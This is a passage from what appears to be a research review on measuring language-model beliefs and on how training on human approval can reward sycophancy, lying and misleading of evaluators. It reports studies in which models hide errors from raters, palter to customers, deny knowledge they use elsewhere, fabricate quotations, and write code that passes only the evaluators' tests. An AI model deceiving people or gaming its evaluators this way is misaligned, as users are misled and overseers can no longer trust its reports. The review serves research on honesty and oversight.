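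Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, produced a reversal like this by telling a model that it was "opposite day". After a few examples, the probe rated false answers to basic science questions as true. They then trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included, which should have made its ratings independent of what the model was supposed to say. Its ratings still reversed during a role-played conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, and during another about chakras. They reversed only for questions on the conversation's topic, and ratings of general scientific facts stayed roughly the same. If the probe had been tracking the facts throughout, the topic shouldn't have mattered. It seems more likely that the probe was tracking what the current speaker would assert, since someone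 who believes in chakras would still accept most of physics.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several published probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They prompted the model to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected the characters' answers and the model's normal ones. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In a second test, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. In a third, the true answer broke an instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, the model was told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

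The table shows the probability that each probe ranks a true answer above a false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
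| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, including questions with instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row themselves. Its training data included cases in which the obedient answer was false, so its perfect score in the last column isn't surprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on them. That success suggests that the model still represents the true answer while playing someone who denies it. Other confounds probably remain. In a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

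A probe can also generalise well by finding something the model doesn't use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of truth and lie at once did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. But pushing activations along that direction made the model slightly less confident in correct answers, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one subject made it more confident. The general direction therefore meets the standard of uniformity but may not meet the standard of use.

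### True statements and popular ones

To separate truth from opinion, experimenters need falsehoods that many people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used historical ones. Models played figures such as Charles Darwin, and the experimenters compared falsehoods that people of the time accepted, such as that an aether carries light, with falsehoods on similar topics that those people would have rejected.

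A probe for past opinion should have rated the accepted falsehoods much higher. Their ratings were slightly higher when the model played the character, but the two groups stayed close. The direction that best separated the groups was also nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. As with the chess models, the near-right angle is weak evidence because the space has so many dimensions.

The models' behaviour was consistent with this. After fine-tuning on a character's answers, a model stated the character's false beliefs fluently but defended them only 14% of the time when told that many experts disagreed, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. A more intensive kind of character training raised the rate for false beliefs to 62%, and the probe's ratings of those beliefs also rose somewhat. So training can apparently move a model from just stating a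 view toward holding it.

These experiments suggest that a model can distinguish the truth from what its character believes, but they don't show that it can distinguish the truth from what reliable authors write today, because modern physics books also reject the aether. A harder test would use falsehoods that most people still repeat, such as the windowpane myth. Even then, a probe that correctly classified them as false might be detecting careful writing rather than truth.

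### Predicting answers from one degree of belief

Researchers can also test whether a model behaves as if it had beliefs, without examining its activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision that depended on it.

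They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) = αⱼ + βⱼ · ln( z / (1 − z) )

where αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. To test this, they estimated z from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models did much worse. Adding a second number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

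Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. For example, a bet that gains two points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above one third. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for the same decision worded differently, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

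This is good evidence of coherence, and of use in a behavioural sense, but a model that consistently simulated one mistaken doctor would also pass. The prompts also gave the models no reason to misreport anything, so the result supports asking a capable model what it thinks only when nothing pushes it toward a particular answer. Measures of confidence can also differ in what they predict. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would go on to give its answer than of whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness.

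### Neutral questions and pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each of their 1,500 examples pairs a factual claim with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. They also ask about the claim three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief about the claim. If the answers agree but the statement under pressure contradicts them, they count the statement as a lie.

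The ten models in the experimenters' main table lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Those models are now well out of date, but it is still useful to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60). When the experimenters later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, its answers agreed with their verdicts 84% of the time.

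MASK infers an intention to mislead from the design of each scenario without testing for it. Some prompts ask the model to draft text for someone else, which a model might treat as ghostwriting. The benchmark also can't detect knowledge that its neutral questions don't bring out. If a model repeats the windowpane myth when asked casually, MASK will record a false belief, even if the model would give the right answer in a technical report.

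### Evidence that a model knows better

All of these measures are hard to check against known lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Experimenters can't prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says without already having a way to detect its beliefs, so they can only verify lies that leave some visible evidence.

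Cooney and colleagues trained models whose lies were visible in their written reasoning. One model was trained to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it answered that it had no information, although it had written in its reasoning that the user was female.

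They trained 13 such models. When the original models lied on instruction, detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85%. On the trained lies, the median was only 50% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A second model that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because the experimenters had chosen lies that the reasoning revealed. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

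The French translation seems to me the most convincing kind of evidence that a model's statements contradict what it knows, because the model uses information in one task that it denies having in another. Consistent answers to neutral questions are enough to measure how often pressure changes a capable model's answers. A probe can add to either kind of evidence if its training separated truth from the expected answer, but a probe alone is too unreliable to show that a particular statement is a lie. Even if none of these methods detects the truth, the model may still represent it in a form they can't detect.

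## What does training on human approval reward?

A model that has stored both answers about old windowpanes has to give one of them when someone asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give the answer that people prefer, which may not be the true one.

### From comparisons to answers

RLHF first fits a reward model to raters' choices between answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. RLHF then trains the language model π to maximise the average reward of its answers minus a KL penalty for drifting from its starting point, π_ref. Neither stage includes a check of answers against the facts, except when a rater does one.

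Shapira and colleagues weight the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a harder push toward reward. At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the penalised reward. It follows that

r(x, y) − (1/β) · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

must be the same for every answer y. Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

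where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times the exponential of its scaled reward.

Suppose the model starts with a 40% chance of answering yes to the windowpane question, and raters prefer whichever answer they believe. If seven in ten raters believe the myth, the reward for "yes" exceeds the reward for "no" by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by (7/3)², or about 5.4. This raises the odds from 0.67 to 3.6 and the probability from 40% to 78%. If only three in ten raters believe the myth, training multiplies the odds by (3/7)², and the probability of "yes" falls to 11%.

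In both cases the model ends up more one-sided than the raters. RLHF can therefore make a model more accurate than a typical rater when most raters are right, and less accurate when most are wrong. (This depends on the strength of the push. With β = 1 and seven believers in ten, "yes" rises only to 61%.)

Whether glass flows appears nowhere in the calculation. It would matter only if it changed what the raters believe.

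### When optimisation increases agreement

Sycophancy is endorsing what a user appears to believe even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much optimisation changes any feature of a model's answers. If g(y) measures the feature, then its average changes by

Cov( g(y), e^(βr(x, y)) ) / Z(x)

where the covariance is over answers from the starting model. Sycophancy increases if answers that endorse the false belief tend to have larger exponential weights than answers that correct it. When every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes

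change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. For a user who believes the windowpane myth, with the reward of "no" set to zero, m₁ is 5.44, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.78. The change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 4.44 / 2.78 = 0.38, which is the rise from 40% to 78%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model is confident. If the model starts with a 1% chance of saying yes, training with the same raters and β raises this to just 5%. So accuracy from pretraining offers some protection against biased raters. But this protection is limited, because with β = 10 the same model would say yes 98% of the time.

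For small β, whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward becomes more common. For larger β, a few answers with extreme rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the rest, which are exceptionally well written, have a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5. If agreement starts at 50%, it rises to 51% with β = 0.2 but falls to 15% with β = 1, because the model learns to produce the excellent corrections. The opposite can happen if the rare answers with very high rewards are flattering.

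### From biased raters to biased rewards

Shapira and colleagues trace a bias in the reward to the raters. They consider every pair of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this average equals the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. When it is positive, optimizing weakly for reward increases sycophancy. If the fit isn't exact, the raters' bias still produces a reward gap if it is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

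The average reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

Raters might favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even when they know it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's mistake, as in the windowpane example. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this effect is strongest when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Separate raters who believe the myth would push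 the model toward telling everyone that glass flows. Users who rate answers to their own questions would instead push it toward telling believers that glass flows and doubters that it doesn't, so the model would benefit more from information about the user than about glass.

Some biases have nothing to do with whether an answer endorses the user's belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters who work under sustained strain, which may change what they reward.

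Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken guess to benchmark questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

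They then drew several answers from a different language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the answers, so this test adds only that the bias carries over from staged answers to another model's ordinary ones.

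The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The experimenters produced the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, so these answers may also have had a warmer or more confident style that the reward models scored higher. At least one prompt had no false belief to correct, since the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The largest reward model had only 7 billion parameters. Even if the figure is accurate, the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts.

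### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is greater than m₀, the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing is

λ = (1/β) · ln( m₁ / m₀ )

and otherwise no penalty is necessary. In the windowpane example λ is 0.85, which cancels the raters' bias and returns the probability of "yes" to 40%. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the model closest to ordinary RLHF's optimum.

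They didn't test the penalty, though Papadatos and Freedman found in 2024 that a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. It also requires someone to identify which of the users' beliefs are false. Where developers can do that, they could often reward the correct answer directly. A model that was wrong 40% of the time before training would also still be wrong 40% of the time afterwards.

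### Truthful comparisons that teach false probabilities

Training on approval can go wrong even when the rater is unbiased. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a judge that never lied or made a mistake. They first trained a small language model to predict which of 12 outcomes would occur when a robot arm pushed a cube past an object it must not touch. For each situation, they simulated 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error to measure how often each outcome occurred. In new layouts, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points.

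They then continued training with comparisons. In each one, the simulator produced an actual outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the model's own probabilities, was

−ln( p(winner) / ( p(winner) + p(loser) ) )

This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulations for that situation.

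Suppose a ball always stops at the left or right end of a shelf, half the time each. Between "left" and "right", each wins half of the comparisons. Between "middle" and "left", "middle" wins whenever the ball stops on the right, because it is closer, and that is also half the time. The same holds for "middle" and "right". All three outcomes win half of their comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each has a probability of one third. The model therefore learns to give "middle" a probability of one third, even though the ball never stops there and every judgement was correct.

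The objective causes the error by treating outcomes that win often as outcomes that happen often. Under this judge, an outcome wins by being close to what happened. A likelihood that includes the judge's rule avoids the error. "Left" beats "middle" only when the ball stops on the left, so a 50% win rate implies a 50% chance of stopping there. The same reasoning gives 50% for the right, which leaves nothing for the middle. When Shi and colleagues trained the model on the same comparisons with such a likelihood, it put at most 1.4 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred.

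More comparisons didn't make the Bradley–Terry model more accurate. It misplaced 33 points of probability with 16 comparisons per situation and 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. Before training, the experimenters had calculated that the objective's optimum would misplace an average of 38 points.

The model's top prediction was right about as often as before, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. With the safety threshold chosen for the original model, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, but required the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Nearly half of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible outcomes, all of which counted as accidents. Removing those outcomes from the list left about 29 percentage points misplaced, but this harmed decisions much less.

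These results come from one small model and one simulated task. The loss is a special case of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues didn't test the usual version, which also penalises drift from a starting model. Something similar could happen with ordinary ratings. Half the raters might believe that glass flows and half that it doesn't, while all of them prefer "it flows a little" to the answer they reject. "It flows a little" would then earn the same reward as the other two answers, even though no rater believes it.

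### What raters can't see

Raters often judge work they have only partly observed. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who sees only the log. With enough comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, given what they infer from the log.

As an invented example, suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the user, a broken one −5 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that shows its errors gets an average reward of 0.5. If it hides them, a failure produces an empty log, which could also mean that the assistant never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure values it at −1, so hiding errors gets an average reward of 2.5. The advantage disappears only if the rater assumes that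 every empty log hides a failure. An assistant that always hides its errors can get this higher reward without knowing whether the installation worked.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Very suspicious raters can cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the assistant tries to prove that it did the work by filling the log with detail the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, RLHF's optimum must show at least one of these problems whenever it differs from the best behaviour.

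They also tried fitting the reward with an explicit model of what a simulated rater believed. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests, though they attribute one of those three results to luck. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. As with the robot, the remedy was to model how the judge reaches a verdict, which is much harder when the judge is a person.

### The truth or what the rater would believe

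A rater who can't see what happened could ask the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to answer such questions honestly. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. If those actions include tampering with the camera, the predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so its activations must contain some information about it. A second network, the reporter, reads these activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they feel sure of the answer.

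Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and reports that. If the labelers are always right on the training cases, the two reporters give identical answers. If the labelers make mistakes that follow from what they see, the human simulator can reproduce those mistakes and get a lower loss. With 50 such mistakes among 10,000 labels, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator's answers differ from 50 of them.

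The human simulator still needs an accurate world model. To predict what a person would conclude from the video, it has to predict what the video will show, which depends on the tampering. It also needs a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. Approval can therefore reward a model for building an accurate picture of the world, including the rater, and for using it to choose an answer, but the answer it rewards is the rater's conclusion.

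Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who planned the tampering could label it correctly even when it would fool an observer. But a reporter that gives the conclusion of the most careful possible human would also match these labels, and would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

Others have tried to change what training favours when the labels can't separate the two reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video.

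Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for worst cases, and they showed that training might produce a human simulator. They also thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, because translating information the predictor already has could be simpler than simulating a person.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume an agent that acts optimally under every possible change to its environment. They first prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent gives the answer the evaluator would believe. An engineer who always misses a certain kind of bug makes a learnable mistake, so the best policy is to say that programs with that bug are fine. If the engineer instead mislabels one program in ten at random,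 no model can predict which ones, and the best policy is still to give the correct answer.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided that the training method is not biased toward some agents over others that perform equally well. Real training methods are biased, for example toward simpler solutions, but nobody knows whether these biases make an agent more likely to simulate the evaluator or to report the truth. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine a model's activations as well as its answers.

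### When approval rewards the truth

Approval rewards accurate answers when raters can see what matters and care about accuracy. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that if raters observe everything relevant, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to what they value, then enough comparisons reveal the value of every outcome up to a constant. RLHF's optimum is then the behaviour the raters want. People nearly meet these conditions when they check a quotation against a document in front of them, but not when they judge a claim about the history of window glass from memory.

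Approval can favour the true answer even when some raters are wrong. In the windowpane calculation, it does so once more than half of them believe that answer. If reading an article by a glass physicist cut the share of raters who believe the myth that glass flows from 70% to 30%, the trained model's error rate would fall from 78% to 11%. The reward would also begin to track the truth, because the physicist would have written something different if glass flowed.

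It helps if the raters' remaining errors are hard to predict. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, checking surprising labels again, and training another AI to point out how a rater might be mistaken. These measures reduce the number of cases in which a model gains by copying an error, but they don't help with facts that raters couldn't establish even with assistance.

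*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the rater's approval with a reward based on how a model's answer compares with those of its peers. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a model whose peers answer truthfully gets the highest expected reward by reporting what its own evidence indicates. This rewards honesty even when no rater knows the answer. But if the model and its peers all learned the windowpane myth from the same corpus, they would repeat it even when answering honestly.

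## Do models trained on approval lose the truth or stop reporting it?

Suppose a model answers the windowpane question correctly before RLHF and incorrectly afterward. The training may have erased what the model had learned about glass, or the model may still represent the fact but no longer report it. A different prompt or a little more training could bring back the correct answer only if the model still represents the fact. The experiments mostly point to a change in reporting, although few of them measured both what the model represents and what it reports.

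### The shopping assistant

The most direct evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. In the paper's simulated shop, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks an assistant which one has some feature. The assistant's prompt contains a feature table that the customer can't see. The researchers varied whether this table listed the feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 cases. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims.

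The table shows how often Llama-3-8b made each claim about the feature.

| What the assistant's table shows | Before: "present" | Before: "unknown" | Before: "absent" | After: "present" | After: "unknown" | After: "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

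The association between fact and claim, measured by Cramér's V (0 is no association, 1 is perfect association), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way.

Some of the new answers misled customers without saying anything false. In one case, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended one for $302. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 vacuum that it said "may meet your requirement", and mentioned the $302 one without saying that it had the filter. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. In their regression, the loss to the customer associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF.

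### What the Bullshit Index measures

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model didn't become confused about the truth so much as stop being committed to reporting it. To test this, they asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and took the probability p that it gave to "yes" as its belief. With y equal to 1 when the assistant claimed that the feature was present and 0 when it claimed that it was absent, their Bullshit Index is

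BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ ) · √( q(1 − q) )

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of claims that are positive, and r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that claims either follow beliefs exactly or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

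Suppose half of the products have a feature, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for those and 0.1 for the rest. If it claims the feature only for the products that have it, the index is 0. If training leads it to also claim the feature for 70% of the others, the index rises to 0.58, although its beliefs haven't changed. But the index would also be 0.58 if the model's claims stayed correct while its beliefs became wrong about 29% of the products. The index rises when the correlation between beliefs and claims falls, which can happen when either becomes less reliable, so a higher index alone can't show that the model's beliefs stayed accurate.

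The belief question also allowed only "yes" or "no". In a third of the cases the table didn't contain the answer, so the model had to guess. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture what a model is uncertain about.

Two other details support their conclusion. Positive claims increased most where the model's measured belief was low. If RLHF had simply taught the model to say yes to everything, its measured beliefs would have risen along with its claims. After RLHF, the model also still said the feature was absent in 25.8% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 1.2% of the cases where it was present. The model couldn't produce that difference without some information about whether the feature was present.

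I think the conclusion is probably right for this task. But the prompt contained the relevant fact, so the experiment shows only that RLHF didn't stop the model from reading it. A model might more easily lose a fact stored in its parameters, like the one about glass.

Liang and colleagues also report index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, in scenarios where the product always had a known flaw. These figures are hard to interpret. If a model correctly believes the product is flawed every time, its beliefs barely vary, so even honest claims can hardly correlate with them.

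### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

An earlier experiment tested real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, now very old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

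Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made evaluators more likely to approve of the models' work.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
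| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An evaluator guessing at random between the two possible answers would have been wrong half the time, less often than the 58.5% in the first row. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazier.

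Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the inventions were more convincing after RLHF. In one case, the model made up quotations full of economic statistics. It also stopped contradicting itself partway through an argument, a flaw that had made many of its wrong answers easy to spot. After RLHF, the programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program that passed the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

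This experiment provides less evidence than the shopping task about whether the models represented the truth, because a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer without having the right one. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe. It had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code on purpose, but it did little better than guessing here. Perhaps the model didn't represent its programs as wrong, or perhaps the probe measured the wrong thing.

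They also trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. So the original models could have become more accurate, but the reward gave them an easier way to score well.

### Worse forecasts of text

If RLHF damaged a model's picture of the world, we might expect the model to become worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions that had been through RLHF, measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse, even on conversations with chat assistants. They still did worse after both kinds of model were trained further on the text being tested.

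They suggest that a model has to restrict its own options to write a long, coherent answer. When they asked an RLHF model 100 times how Python and JavaScript differ, nearly all the answers shared several long passages, word for word and in the same order. The pretrained models' answers did not share passages in this way. The RLHF model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 90% on text it had written, compared with less than 70% for the pretrained model.

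A model can be worse at predicting text and still give more accurate information about the world. One that gave the correct answer about windowpanes a probability of 99% in every context would be much more truthful about glass than the best predictor of the invented corpus, but its loss on that corpus would be 2.82 nats, compared with 0.425. The failure to recover through further training is more worrying, since it suggests that the change affects more than the choice of output. But Li, Shi and colleagues say that this failure doesn't settle whether the old ability is still hidden in the network. Chat models have also usually had supervised training on example conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

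### Overconfidence and its repair

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that a model's confidence can change while its knowledge stays about the same. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less closely after further training. Yet the model's average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after.

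*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer open models. It measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right 81.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 83.2% after, while its calibration error rose from 4.0 to 13.7 points. All six models became more accurate and less calibrated, and their calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points. "Instruction tuning" here covers all training after pretraining, so training on approval may explain only part of the rise.

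The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied the same answer. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the experimenters asked. A model's knowledge of the subject can't depend on who gave the answer, so this part of the overconfidence must be in what the model reports. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error. This improvement may be overstated, because the test asked about all four options for each question, and three of them were wrong. Lowering a model's confidence in everything would therefore have reduced the error too.

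Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why calibration arises in pretraining and then disappears. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered briefly. As in the proof about hallucinations, this is because an overconfident model could reduce its log loss just by scaling its confidence down. A reward for preferred answers creates no such pressure. Reasoning at length before answering also broke calibration, even in pretrained models, presumably because a model can't easily predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

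Developers can restore much of the lost calibration. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's log-probabilities by the same number and rescales the results to add up to one. Dividing by two turns a confidence of 98% between two options into 87.5%. The top answer never changes, so any calibration this restores requires no new knowledge. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from a particular subject, in some cases with an added penalty for miscalibration. Calibration error fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and the models kept or improved their performance. The training used correct answers, so it may have taught the models new information as well as uncovering what they already knew.

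Even if the repair is this easy, developers still release miscalibrated models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that this is because they mostly don't measure calibration, and training improves what they measure.

### Preferences for accuracy

Preference training can also make a model more truthful. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 became more factual after post-training, which included comparisons designed for that purpose. To make them, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in an answer, rewrite the answer without them and check the new version, repeating the process up to five times. If the check found no hallucinations, OpenAI added both answers to the reward model's data, with the corrected one marked as better. With these measures, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version.

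GPT-4 found the errors itself, so it must already have had much of the information needed to avoid them. Training then made it more likely to use that information in its first answer. The shopping assistant was trained by a similar method, but the comparisons favoured a satisfied customer instead of accuracy, and the effect was the reverse. As with the reward based on peers' answers, though, this training would not correct a misconception that the checker shares.

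### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

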